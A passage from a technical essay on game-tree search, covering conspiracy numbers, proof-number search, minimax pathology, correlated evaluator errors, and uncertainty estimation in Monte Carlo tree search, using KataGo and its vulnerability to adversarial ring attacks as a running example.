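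When a demand reaches a leaf, the program expands that leaf to check whether it can meet the demand. The original search picked one leaf at a time, but this one selects a set of leaves in each pass, so the work is easier to divide among processors.

Lorenz and colleagues found the method stronger than alpha-beta on a recognised set of tactical chess positions, which suit a search that follows forced lines. They also entered a program called Ulysses in a full tournament and reported creditable results, including reasonable play in positions without tactics.

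Lorenz later fixed the target at two, so that no single faulty evaluation could change the chosen move, and used this search in the parallel chess program P.ConNerS. The program won a computer chess championship in Paderborn in 1999. At another tournament there that year, with 30 entrants, it scored three points from seven games, according to ICGA Tournaments' *P.ConNerS*. In 2000 it won a grandmaster tournament in Lippstadt.

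These results are much better than those of the original search, and they show that a program can require a second reason for its moves and still play strong chess. It is unclear how much of the strength came from this requirement, because P.ConNerS could also search in parallel, with a speed-up of about 50 on 159 processors. A fair test would give alpha-beta the same evaluator and hardware, and would use opponents who look for the evaluator's mistakes, since the target of two is meant to guard against those mistakes.

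### Proof-number search

Conspiracy numbers had their clearest success in proof-number search, which Victor Allis and colleagues published in 1994. It removes the evaluator and is used to answer a yes-or-no question, usually whether the first player can force a win. Each leaf is proved, disproved or unknown. A position's proof number is the smallest number of unknown leaves that must turn out to be wins for the position to be a proved win. Its disproof number is the smallest number that must turn out not to be wins for the win to be disproved.

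Proof and disproof numbers follow the same recursion as conspiracy numbers, but with only two outcomes. An unknown leaf has a proof number of 1 and a disproof number of 1. A won leaf has a proof number of 0 and a disproof number of infinity. At any other node, the proof number is the minimum of the children's proof numbers if the first player moves and their sum if the opponent moves. The disproof number swaps these rules, using the children's disproof numbers.

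Suppose the first player has two moves, one with three unknown replies and the other with two. The moves' proof numbers are 3 and 2, so the root's is 2. The program searches the second move first and expands one of its replies. If that reply leads to a win for the first player, only the other reply remains to be proved. If it leads to a loss, the move is disproved, its proof number becomes infinite, and the program switches to the first move.

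Conspiracy number search stops when the remaining alternatives need enough conspirators, whereas proof-number search continues until it has proved one answer and ruled out the other. No evaluation error can then change the result, because the rules of the game determine the value of every leaf in the proof. The method helped Schaeffer's team prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw with best play.

However, the search may have no answer until it finishes. Vu and colleagues note that it can solve endgames but cannot choose a move in the opening or middle game, where the proof would be far too large. In those phases, a program has to rely on an evaluator and can usually get only a finite conspiracy number.

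### Using the counts to adjust a move's value

Vu and colleagues used conspiracy numbers to change the scores of moves instead of deciding where to search. Their idea is that a value needing many conspirators is unlikely to be the true one. They weight each possible value x by 1/CN(x), where CN(x) is its conspiracy number, and take the average:

$$\text{adjusted value}=\frac{\int x/CN(x)\,dx}{\int 1/CN(x)\,dx}$$

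The current value has a conspiracy number of 0, so it gets a weight of 1 to avoid dividing by zero. In the worked example, using only whole scores from 2 to 8, the adjusted value of A is about 4.6 before the deeper search and 5.1 after it, although its minimax value is 5 both times. Part of the increase comes from the asymmetry described earlier: the new layer made A harder to lower but not harder to raise. Vu and colleagues avoid this by using trees in which both sides have the same number of moves. They chose the weight 1/CN(x) by intuition and say that other functions might work as well.

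The method was tested in Othello with two hand-written evaluators. All the programs searched five moves ahead, and each pairing played 40 games, starting from positions in tournament games. With the weaker evaluator, the program that used adjusted values throughout beat plain alpha-beta 28 points to 12. With the stronger one, it lost 19 to 21, a nearly even result.

A score as lopsided as 28 to 12 would occur in about one in 60 matches between equal players, but Vu and colleagues played six such pairings, so the chance of at least one such score is roughly one in ten. Their other matches weaken the case further. When programs with the weaker evaluator played those with the stronger one, plain alpha-beta scored 59.5 points out of 120 and the program with adjusted values scored 50, a contradiction that Vu and colleagues acknowledge.

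The comparison also favours the new method because it matches the two methods on search depth instead of time. Calculating conspiracy numbers requires the full tree, whereas alpha-beta skips much of it. With the same time per move, alpha-beta could have searched deeper than five moves.

### Why a second reason helps so much

There is a better argument for the count than these match results. Suppose each leaf under A has a 1 per cent chance of being so overrated that its correct score is below 3, and that the errors are independent, which they are not if the leaves share a blind spot. Before the deeper search, A is really worse than B if either of its two leaves is overrated in this way. The chance is

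$$1-0.99^2\approx 2\%$$

After the deeper search, both leaves in one position or all three in the other must be wrong, and the chance falls to

$$1-(1-0.01^2)(1-0.01^3)\approx 0.01\%$$

The program has added three leaves and made this mistake about 200 times less likely. Leaves that added no alternatives would not have brought a similar gain. If A had depended on one leaf at the end of a long forced line, the chance of the mistake would have stayed at 1 per cent or more, however long the line was.

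*Error Propagation in Game Trees* (Doerr and Lorenz, 2006) proves more generally that the largest number of separate plans for establishing a property of the root determines how the quality of the leaf scores affects the quality of the root's value. Two plans are separate if they share no leaf, so a single wrong leaf can spoil only one of them. In the example, one plan for keeping A at 5 or more uses one of the two leaves scored 5 in the first position and the 6 in the second. A separate plan uses the other 5 in the first position and the 5 in the second.

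The number of separate plans equals the conspiracy number for lowering a position's value, because both follow the same rules. At a max node, the number is the sum over the program's moves, since a plan can use any of them. At a min node, it is the smallest number among the replies, since a plan must answer all of them.

*Error Propagation in Game Trees* shows that in games with dice, many separate plans still make the root robust, but the root can also be robust without them. This is probably because averaging over the possible rolls can cancel errors that a minimum or maximum would pass on.

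Monte Carlo tree search also averages evaluations, so the recursion doesn't apply to programs such as KataGo, but a rough count is still possible. In the earlier table of three moves, A had an average of 0.55 over 80 visits and B had 0.50. Changing one leaf under A from a certain win to a certain loss lowers A's average by 1/80, or 0.0125, so five such changes would bring A below B. But the program chooses its move by visit count, and each changed score would also have changed where later visits went. The number of wrong evaluations needed to change the move therefore depends on when in the search they occur.

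## Does the count still protect when one blind spot affects many positions?

A conspiracy number is the number of evaluations an adversary must corrupt to change the program's move only if errors at different leaves are separate events, and nothing in the tree ensures that they are. They would be separate for someone who could tamper with stored scores one at a time. An opponent in a game can only influence which positions arise, but a single plan can put the same misjudged formation into every leaf.

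Suppose a decision stands unless three leaves are all wrong, and the evaluator misjudges each with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases. Now suppose that about a tenth of the errors have a common cause, a pattern that occurs once in a thousand cases and spoils every leaf when it does. The evaluator still misjudges about 1 per cent of positions, so a test on single positions would show no difference. But if q is the chance of the pattern and ε = 0.009 is the rate of separate errors, the chance that all k leaves fail is

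$$q+(1-q)\,\varepsilon^k$$

| Leaves that must all be wrong | Independent errors | With the shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The third leaf makes the failure a hundred times rarer when errors are independent, but almost no rarer with the shared pattern. In the previous section's worked example, if the pattern can affect all the leaves under A, the deeper search cuts the chance of a mistake 17-fold, from 1.9 per cent to 0.11 per cent, instead of 200-fold.

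Against an attacker, q isn't fixed either. Large, vulnerable rings are rare in ordinary Go games, but the cyclic attacker tries to build one in every game. A single ring can produce more wrong scores than the count allows for.

### When independence makes search worse

Independent errors also have drawbacks for a search. Older work on search pathology, in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, found the problem in trees whose leaves had too little in common.

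Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, compared two versions of board splitting, a game devised by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of 1s and 0s. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. If that square holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. The evaluator counts the 1s still on the board.

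In Pearl's version, each square gets its number independently. In Nau's version, every move gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square gets a 1 if the values along the path to it have a positive sum. Squares reached by similar paths therefore tend to hold the same number. Nau looked at positions 14 moves from the end in which one move wins and the other loses, and calculated how often minimax picks the winning one.

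| Search depth | Independent squares | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |

With independent squares, a 12-move search does no better than chance, even though the evaluator is far more accurate near the end of the game. Every large branch contains a similar mix of scores, so after many rounds of taking maxima and minima, the two moves get nearly the same value. The search therefore loses the small but real difference between the moves in the evaluator's initial scores.

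Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved a general theorem. Let h be the highest score the evaluator e can give, and suppose every position g has at least a chance c of getting it. Suppose also that there is a number p such that

$$\Pr[e(g)=h \mid C]\;\ge\;\frac{\Pr[e(g)=h]}{p}$$

whatever conditions C we place on the scores of other positions at the same depth. This is the independence premise in a weakened form: low scores elsewhere may make a top score at g less likely, but only by a factor of p. If every position has b moves and c/p exceeds a threshold w(b), the chance that all the moves tie at h approaches 1 as the search deepens, and the program has to choose at random. The threshold is the solution of

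$$(1-w)^b = w$$

It is 0.38 for two moves, 0.16 for ten and 0.06 for fifty. With more moves, at least one is more likely to get the top score by luck.

Nau's simulations fit this. Seven moves from the end of Pearl's version, searching to depth five instead of depth one raised the share of correct decisions from 76 to 81 per cent when each position had two moves, but lowered it from 59 to 54 per cent when each had five. In the version with similar neighbours and five moves per position, the deeper search raised the share from 97 per cent to almost 100.

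### Why chess and Go mostly escape

A single move in chess or Go usually changes little, so strong positions tend to lead to other strong positions. Nau thinks this is one reason why deeper search helps in such games. Pearl had a different explanation. He showed that in a certain class of games the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology. He suggested that real games meet this condition because some lines end early, in positions whose value is exact. The evaluator that eliminated pathology in board splitting in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* supports Pearl's explanation, because it recognised certain forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s, and so gave exact values well before the end of the game.

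Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue in *Why Minimax Works* that a lower probability of error in deeper searches is enough for minimax to work, without any other special property of the tree. Presumably the error has to fall fast enough with depth, since Nau's evaluator also improved with depth and the pathology persisted.

Searching deeper can still lead to worse decisions in some positions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such pathological situations in two chess endgames and in the African game kalah. According to Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, these made up between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of the chess positions, although deeper search helped overall.

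Zuckerman and colleagues also explain where pathology starts, and their explanation comes close to counting conspirators. Take a position with two moves and an evaluator that is wrong with probability e, independently for each. If both moves win, the position looks lost only if both scores are wrong. If both moves lose, one wrong score is enough to make it look won. The chances of a mistake are

$$e^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-e)^2$$

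or 1 per cent and 19 per cent when e is 0.10. In the second case, looking one move ahead is worse than scoring the position directly, which is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. The search that Zuckerman and colleagues built tracks these error rates and keeps the direct score where it is more reliable. In Pearl's game, with an evaluator that was wrong 20 per cent of the time, it made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax at depth seven. They concede that real evaluators break the independence assumption, because an evaluator that is wrong about one position is probably wrong about the positions that follow it.

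More search can also lead Monte Carlo tree search to choose worse moves, at least in artificial games. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) generated games and set how often an inferior move throws away a win. When inferior moves always did, UCT made worse decisions with more search under every setting they tried. When they did so half the time, the problem almost disappeared. Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that if UCT spreads its visits widely enough, more search can worsen its decisions even with a perfect evaluator, because the averages beneath good and bad moves converge. UCT lacks the policy prior that concentrates KataGo's visits, so the result may not carry over to KataGo.

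### The same resemblance weakens the count

Neighbouring positions have similar true values, which protects minimax from pathology. But their values are similar because the positions share most of the board, so an evaluator that misjudges a shared feature will misjudge it in all of them. Games that suit minimax are therefore likely to be games in which the conspirators' errors are not independent.

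Shared errors can even improve the choice of a move. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadikov and colleagues on the endgame of king and rook against king, where deeper search could make the values less accurate and the decisions better. The evaluator's bias was similar at all the leaves, so their order survived. If the scores of two moves have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error in the difference between them has standard deviation

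$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For σ = 0.10, this falls from 0.14 when the errors are independent to 0.045 when their correlation is 0.9.

So it matters which leaves share the error. If it raises every move's score by the same amount, the program still picks the right move. If it raises the scores of one move and all the fallbacks beneath it, the fallbacks no longer protect against the error. A ring seems to cause the second kind of error. KataGo overrates the positions where it ignores the ring, while the positions where it saves the ring really are good. It scores both as wins, so the scores do little to favor saving the ring.

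Exact values don't involve this trade-off. A finished game in the middle of the tree helps prevent pathology and also strengthens the conspiracy count.

### How KataGo learns shared errors during a search

KataGo treats errors at different leaves as related, using a method its documentation calls subtree value bias correction. The same tactic often appears in many branches of a search. If the network misjudges it each time, an ordinary search has to discover the mistake separately in each branch. KataGo measures the mistake where the search has gone deep and subtracts part of it elsewhere.

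For each position n with at least one successor in the tree, let u(n) be the network's own score, N(n) the number of visits to its successors and s(n) the average value those visits found. The search treats s(n) as the better estimate, so the observed error is

$$\text{error}(n)=u(n)-s(n)$$

KataGo then groups positions into buckets. Two positions share a bucket if the same player made the last move, the last two moves were on the same points, the 5×5 area around the last move looks the same, and the same stones there are in atari, meaning one move from capture. Any point where the ko rule currently forbids a move must also match. The bias of bucket B is a weighted average of the errors in it:

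$$\text{bias}(B)=\frac{\sum_{n\in B}\text{error}(n)\,N(n)^{0.8}}{\sum_{n\in B}N(n)^{0.8}}$$

Positions with more search beneath them count for more. KataGo corrects the network's score for every position in the bucket, including new leaves, and uses the corrected score in the usual average:

$$u'(n)=u(n)-0.35\times\text{bias}(B)$$

$$\text{value}(n)=\frac{u'(n)+N(n)\,s(n)}{1+N(n)}$$

Suppose the network scored one position 0.40 too high, judging by 100 visits to its successors, and another in the same bucket 0.10 too high, judging by ten. The weights are about 39.8 and 6.3, so the bias, which is the weighted average of the two errors, is 0.36. KataGo subtracts part of this bias from a new leaf in the bucket, so a leaf with a score of 0.50 enters the search at about 0.37. As the search continues, KataGo updates the bias and revises the scores of earlier positions when it next visits them.

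According to the documentation, the correction adds 30 to 60 Elo points, enough to win 54 to 59 games in 100 against the same program without it. Older Go programs also reused results from similar moves elsewhere in the tree, but most of these methods stopped helping once networks became strong. The documentation suggests that this one still helps because it transfers only the error. A tactic's value depends on the rest of the board, which the network evaluates far better than a local pattern can, but the network's error about the tactic may stay much the same as the rest of the board changes.

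The correction should work best on a short tactic that recurs in many branches and whose outcome becomes clear within a few moves. The gift attack fits that description better than the cyclic attack, but the search would still have to examine the attacker's best reply, which has a low prior, before it had an error to learn from.

A ring escapes the correction in two ways. KataGo measures the network's error against scores from the same network a few moves later. If the network overrates a position by b, and every leaf beneath it by b as well, then with a true value of v,

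$$\text{error}(n)=(v+b)-(v+b)=0$$

The search can't detect most of a blind spot until some line reaches the capture. Even then, KataGo records the error in a bucket defined by the last two moves and a 5×5 area. A ring of stones can be much larger than that, and either player can move elsewhere and put the next leaf in a different bucket while the ring stays on the board. The gain in Elo measures general playing strength, so it can't show whether the correction helps against an opponent who looks for such errors.

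### Counting causes instead of leaves

A natural fix is to count causes of error instead of leaves. Each leaf gets a label for whatever would make its score wrong, and leaves with the same cause share a label. The new count is the smallest number of causes that could together change the chosen move.

In the earlier example, A falls below B if both leaves in one position are overrated, or all three in the other, so the ordinary count is two. If both leaves in the two-leaf position contain the same ring, misjudging that ring can overrate both, and the repaired count is one. If the ring instead appears in one leaf of each position, the program still has a sound leaf to fall back on in both, and the repaired count stays at two.

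The recursion for conspiracy numbers can't compute the fewest causes that would change the root's value, because it adds the counts from separate branches and would count a shared cause more than once. Counting each cause only once is hard in general. Suppose the program has many moves with two replies each, and lowering the root's value requires a wrong evaluation of at least one reply to every move. Finding the fewest causes that would produce these errors is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so an exact answer may be infeasible to compute for a large tree.

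Programs that average their leaf scores need a different repair. If the errors of n leaves all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent leaves. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred leaves are worth about nine, and no number of leaves is worth more than ten. This describes typical positions, though, and an attacker can steer towards positions where the correlation is close to one.

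Assigning the labels is harder than doing the arithmetic. KataGo's buckets could serve as labels, but they would separate leaves that share a ring. Broader labels would group too many leaves together. Nearly all the leaves in a search share most of the stones at the root, so if any shared formation counted as a possible cause, almost every decision would have a count of one. To choose labels between these extremes, a developer has to know which features of a position mislead the evaluator, in which direction, and how easily an opponent can produce them.

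Wu could not confirm that rings were such a feature until the attack drew attention to them. A developer who had known about rings earlier could have computed a better count, but could also have added rings to KataGo's training games.

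## How can a search tell which evaluations to distrust?

A program could manage without a developer's labels for causes of error if every leaf score came with an estimate of how wrong it might be. The search would need a way to combine these estimates, and they would have to be large where the evaluator fails. Researchers have had workable rules for combining estimates for decades, but good estimates are harder to get.

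### Ranges instead of scores

In *The B\* Tree Search Algorithm*, Hans Berliner (1978) gave each position an optimistic value and a pessimistic value, and the true value should lie between them. If the program is to move, a position takes the highest optimistic value and the highest pessimistic value among its successors. If the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest of each. The search stops when one move's pessimistic value is at least as high as every other move's optimistic value.

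Suppose move A is worth between 10 and 19, B between 8 and 14, and C between 5 and 11. A looks best, but it might be worth 10 and B 14. To prove A is best, the program can search beneath A until A's pessimistic value reaches 14, or search beneath B and C until neither can be worth more than 10. In Berliner's simulations, aiming for a level in between, such as 12, worked slightly better because both kinds of search then contribute to the proof.

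B\* needs no depth limit and stops early when only one move makes sense. On artificial trees where an ordinary best-first search examined more than 1,000 positions, the best version of B\* examined about a third as many.

B\* always chooses the best move if every range contains the true value, but that is a strong condition. Berliner tested a mild violation by letting 5 per cent of positions have successors with ranges 50 per cent wider than their own, and the search took 5 to 10 per cent more work. He does not report how often the program chose a wrong move. A range that is both narrow and wrong could be more dangerous than a wrong score, because a narrow range leads the program to stop searching.

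### Probabilities instead of ranges

A range also doesn't show how likely each value in it is. *B\* Probability Based Search* (Berliner and McConnell, 1994) compares two positions with the program to move. In position A, it has three moves, each worth between 0 and 99. In position B, it has one such move, another worth between −20 and 40, and a third worth between −40 and 15. Both positions get the range 0 to 99, but A is better because if the first move the program tries turns out badly, it has two others with the same range.

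Probability distributions capture the difference. Let F(x) be the probability that a move is worth x or less. The best move is worth x or less only if all of them are, so if the values are independent, the distribution of the maximum is the product

$$F_{\max}(x)=\prod_i F_i(x)$$

When the opponent chooses, the lowest value exceeds x only if every value does:

$$1-F_{\min}(x)=\prod_i \bigl(1-F_i(x)\bigr)$$

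If all values within a range are equally likely, a move worth between 0 and 99 has a 19 per cent chance of being worth more than 80. The chance that position A offers such a move is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{80}{99}\right)^3\approx 47\%$$

while for B it is still 19 per cent. The best move in A is worth 74 on average and the best in B about 51. Minimax, given the midpoint of each range as a score, would value both positions at 49.5.

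The higher figure for A is an average over what the program might find out. If the program had to choose among the three moves now, it could expect only 49.5. *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* argues that minimax misvalues positions because a player who reaches one can search beyond the edge of the original tree, and so will know more when it chooses. But the extra knowledge helps only if the later search reveals the best move in time to play it, which KataGo's search usually fails to do with rings.

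The product rule has the same weakness as conspiracy numbers: it treats errors as independent. If a single shared error determines the values of all three moves in A, the chance of finding one worth more than 80 is 19 per cent, not 47. At the opponent's turn, assuming independence makes the program underestimate its chances. If each of three replies leaves it an 80 per cent chance of reaching some target, the product is 51 per cent, but the correct figure is 80 per cent if the program would reach the target after either all of the replies or none of them.

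Berliner and McConnell built their method into the chess machine Hitech, which multiplies probabilities only at the opponent's turns. At its own turns, it keeps the distribution of its best move and ignores the alternatives. Five moves refuted by the same reply are not really five options, so Hitech puts moves with the same best reply into a "reply group" and counts each group once. These groups resemble the labels for causes of error described earlier, and the program finds them automatically. But they identify moves that fail to the same reply, not moves that the evaluator misjudges for the same reason. Berliner and McConnell justify the grouping only by saying that Hitech behaved better with it.

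Berliner had first tried to add conspiracy numbers to B\*. These count how many scores must change to overturn a conclusion. He found that in practice one or two changes could overturn so many conclusions that the counts rarely distinguished between them. He blames this for the failure of conspiracy search in game playing. Probabilities can distinguish between conclusions that have the same count.

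Hitech estimated its probabilities crudely, from two shallow searches. The first gave each move a realistic value, and the second, in which the same side got an extra move, gave an optimistic one. If these were 20 and 250, Hitech treated every value in between as equally likely. The extra move shows what a side is threatening, but it can also suggest threats that aren't real. For example, a piece could take a well-guarded pawn and use the extra move to escape, so Hitech needed special rules to discount such captures.

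Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, trained the evaluator itself to give a distribution of possible errors for each position. Their program used the distributions to choose its move and to decide which leaves to expand, preferring those where more search was most likely to improve the choice. Baum and Smith acknowledge that real games violate the independence assumption significantly, but their method still played better than minimax on the same tree. This supports using rough probabilities against ordinary opponents, who don't look for positions where the assumption fails.

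### Four ways to estimate a network's error

A value network gives one number, so the program has to get its uncertainty from somewhere else.

The most direct method is to use an ensemble. The developer trains several networks from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different parts of the data, then measures how far their scores spread. The networks should agree on positions where the training data settle the answer, and extrapolate differently elsewhere. Scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 suggest that the data settle a position's value, while scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 suggest that they don't, although the average is the same. The spread doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share. Five separate networks also need five times the computation per leaf, so the program can search only a fifth as many leaves in the same time.

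Dropout produces a similar spread of scores from one network. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any of them. If it keeps doing this at run time and scores the same position several times, the scores vary. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues, 2019) mentions that Moerland and colleagues used dropout in this way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, with a separate distribution for chance. Only one network has to be trained, but each leaf still needs several passes. Because the scores all come from one trained network, they are likely to have more errors in common than scores from separate networks. The size of the spread also depends on how many units the developer chose to switch off.

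Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar a position is, using two networks separate from the value network. Both start with random weights. One never changes, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's arbitrary outputs on the positions that the program trains on. The second network should match the first closely on familiar positions and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the mismatch measures novelty. This is different from measuring error, because a new position can be easy to judge and the value network can be wrong about a kind of position that appeared often in training.

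The fourth method is to train the network to predict its own error. KataGo has had an output for this since 2021. During self-play, KataGo records the value V that its search finds at each turn, and then compares the network's short-term prediction v with a weighted average of the values from that turn onwards:

$$y_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k V_{t+k},\qquad \lambda\approx\tfrac56$$

The current turn has a weight of 17 per cent, the next 14 per cent and the one after that 12 per cent, so the average covers roughly the next six turns. The error output learns to predict the squared difference between the network's evaluation, v, and this average, y. If v were 0.80 and y were 0.40, the target would be 0.16. KataGo's developers inspected the output by hand and found that it was low in calm positions and high in the middle of unresolved fights.

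This adds almost no computation at run time, because the network produces the estimate along with the score. It also measures error directly, whereas random network distillation measures only novelty. But like KataGo's bias correction, it can miss a ring because it measures error against a search that uses the same network. The network could learn to predict a large error in the last few turns before the opponent captures a ring, when the value collapses, but self-play produces few such examples.

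### Epistemic Monte Carlo tree search

Once leaves have uncertainties, MCTS needs a way to carry them to the root. The most complete method is in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022), which describes uncertainty as a variance, the square of a standard deviation.

The search begins with the local uncertainty η of a move, which measures how unfamiliar that single step is. The program can estimate η with random network distillation, or by counting how often it has made the move in that position and taking roughly one divided by the count.

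Local uncertainty is not enough, because a familiar position can lead straight into unknown territory. So the program also trains a network to estimate the uncertainty still to come, using the uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed in 2018:

$$u(s,a)=\eta(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

Here s is a position, a is a move, s′ is the position it leads to, and π(a′|s′) is the probability that the program then plays a′. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. It is squared because scaling a quantity by γ scales its variance by γ². Suppose γ is 0.9 and the move is completely familiar, so η is 0. The program then plays a move with no uncertainty three times in four, and otherwise one with an uncertainty of 0.40. The average uncertainty of the next move is 0.10, so u is 0.81 × 0.10, or 0.081, all of which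 comes from what may follow the familiar move.

The estimate of u comes from a network too, and may be wrong in exactly the unfamiliar positions where it matters. At each new leaf, the program therefore uses

$$\max\!\left(\hat u,\ \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

where û is the network's estimate. The second term is the uncertainty that would result if every later step were as unfamiliar as this one. With η at 0.05 and γ at 0.9 it comes to 0.26, and this overrides a network estimate of, say, 0.02.

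The program then passes the variance up the tree alongside the score. At each step, it multiplies the variance by γ² and adds any uncertainty about the reward. In games such as chess and Go, the rules fix the rewards, so only the leaf's uncertainty is left.

Each move collects many such backups, and the program has to decide how uncertain their average is. With independent errors, a hundred leaves would cut a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.01, as before. Oren and colleagues reject that assumption, because the same network scored all hundred leaves. They use an upper limit that holds however closely the errors are related:

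$$\sigma(\text{average})\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i$$

For the hundred leaves, the limit is 0.10. More visits make the program more confident only if they reach leaves that are more certain. This improves on plain averaging and the product rule because a shared error no longer disappears from the estimate just because it occurs many times.

However, the search can only pass up uncertainty that the estimate already includes. The derivation assumes that the learned values are unbiased, so that the variance describes the spread around the true value. If self-play teaches nearly every network to overrate rings, and the uncertainty measure doesn't register rings as unfamiliar, the search will pass a low uncertainty up to the root despite the error.

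When choosing which move to visit, the search replaces the average value q with q + βσ. A positive β makes it favour uncertain moves, which helps a program discover things during training. Oren and colleagues tested only this use, though they also propose a negative β for caution. One of their tests was Deep Sea, a grid where the only worthwhile reward lies at the end of a single path and each correct step towards it carries a small penalty. On a 40 × 40 grid, AlphaZero with the new search found the reward in 94 per cent of runs, and in those runs took about 10,500 steps on average to first reach it. A version that had the same uncertainty estimates but did not pass them through the search tree took about 22,800. Ordinary AlphaZero never found the reward in 20 runs.

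In a second test, the program had to write short pieces of code in a language with a single instruction. Here the choice of estimator made a clear difference. Counting exact states worked, but the program found a correct solution much sooner when it treated states with the same code input and output as identical. None of these tests had an opponent.

### Planning with several value networks

Miłoś and colleagues put an ensemble inside the search and compared ways of turning its members' scores into a choice. Suppose three networks score two moves:

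| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Move B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

B wins on the mean score, with or without a bonus for spread. If each network votes for the move it scores highest, A wins by two votes to one. Each vote counts the same however strongly the network prefers its move, so one network that greatly overrates a move can't outweigh the other two. Miłoś and colleagues suggest that voting may help where a move could do irreversible harm.

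They tested the bonus in a simplified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 24 rooms and one reward, in the treasure room. A single network solved it in none of 43 runs. An ensemble that used only the mean solved it in 2 of 40 runs, and one that added the standard deviation solved it in 30 of 37. Nearly all the benefit came from the standard deviation rather than averaging, which is good evidence that the standard deviation indicated where the program had not yet been.

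In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, an ensemble of three voting networks solved 89.0 per cent of randomly generated puzzles, against 84.7 per cent for a single network. The gain is modest, and the puzzles don't adapt to the solver, whereas an attacker would look for a position in which at least two of the three networks overrate the same move.

### KataGo's uncertainty-weighted playouts

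KataGo uses its predicted errors to decide how much each leaf counts. A playout is one visit, and KataGo gives it a weight that falls roughly in proportion as the predicted error u rises:

$$w_i\approx\frac{c}{u_i+u_0},\qquad q=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The small constant u₀ stops a leaf with a very confident evaluation from dominating the average. For example, a move might have three leaves, one with an uncertain score of 0.90 and two with confident scores of 0.50. The plain average is 0.63. If the uncertain leaf counts as half a visit and the others as one and a half each, the average falls to 0.56.

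The weights also replace the visit counts in the PUCT formula. A move whose leaves all have doubtful evaluations counts as having fewer visits than it really has, so the search returns to it sooner. The same release also made KataGo explore more widely wherever the scores beneath a position vary a lot. The two changes made KataGo stronger in ordinary play.

A doubtful low score loses as much weight as a doubtful high one, so the weighting is not pessimistic. It also changes a move's value only when some leaves under the move are more doubtful than others, because equal weights cancel in the average. So even if the error output did recognise rings, a ring present in all the leaves under a move would leave that move's value unchanged. The search would visit the move more, but this helps only if the extra visits reach the capture.

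### When the estimates fail

How much these methods help depends on how good their uncertainty estimates are. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) studies programs with a faulty model of what their moves do, a problem that doesn't arise in chess or Go. In simplified Atari games, steering the search away from uncertain parts of the model recovered some or all of the performance lost to the model's errors, but the result depended very strongly on how precise the learned uncertainty estimates were.

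The best evidence from a board game comes from Tak, a two-player strategy game without chance. In *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by two of the inventors of Epistemic MCTS, Vadocz (2024) tried to combine that search with random network distillation, but the distillation never worked. During training, the mismatch between the two networks shrank about as fast for positions the program had not trained on as for those it had. The gap between the two groups was smaller than the difference caused by the size of the numbers that encode the board. Vadocz rescaled the inputs in several ways, gave the two networks different designs and varied how often the program trained on each position, but none of these changes reliably separated the two groups.

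Vadocz then replaced distillation with two forms of memory. One recorded exactly which positions the program had seen. After a few random moves nearly every position was new, so this record could not guide the search. The other treated similar positions as the same, and it soon marked most early positions as seen, including ones deliberately kept out of the training data. Both led the program to visit a greater variety of positions, but neither made it stronger. With only one to three training runs per version, the comparison could have missed a small effect.

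An exact memory would have the same trouble in Go, where almost every middle-game position is new. A memory based on similarity would have to separate boards with a vulnerable ring from nearly identical boards where the ring has a gap, while ignoring thousands of differences that don't matter. It isn't trained to do this. Vadocz suggests measuring disagreement among several value networks instead, because a position that good players disagree about is probably unclear.

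## Do several value networks make the same mistakes?

Disagreement among value networks is a useful warning only if the networks make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same position, their scores agree and the position looks well understood.

### How much of the error shows up as disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has M members, each with error variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. Each error then has a part that all the members share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the scores leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the rest by M, so the error variance of the average is

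$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

The spread between members contains only the individual parts, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. Its expected variance is

$$s^2(1-r)$$

For five members, as shares of one member's error variance, these come to:

| Correlation r | Error variance of the average | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
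| 0.4 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 5% |
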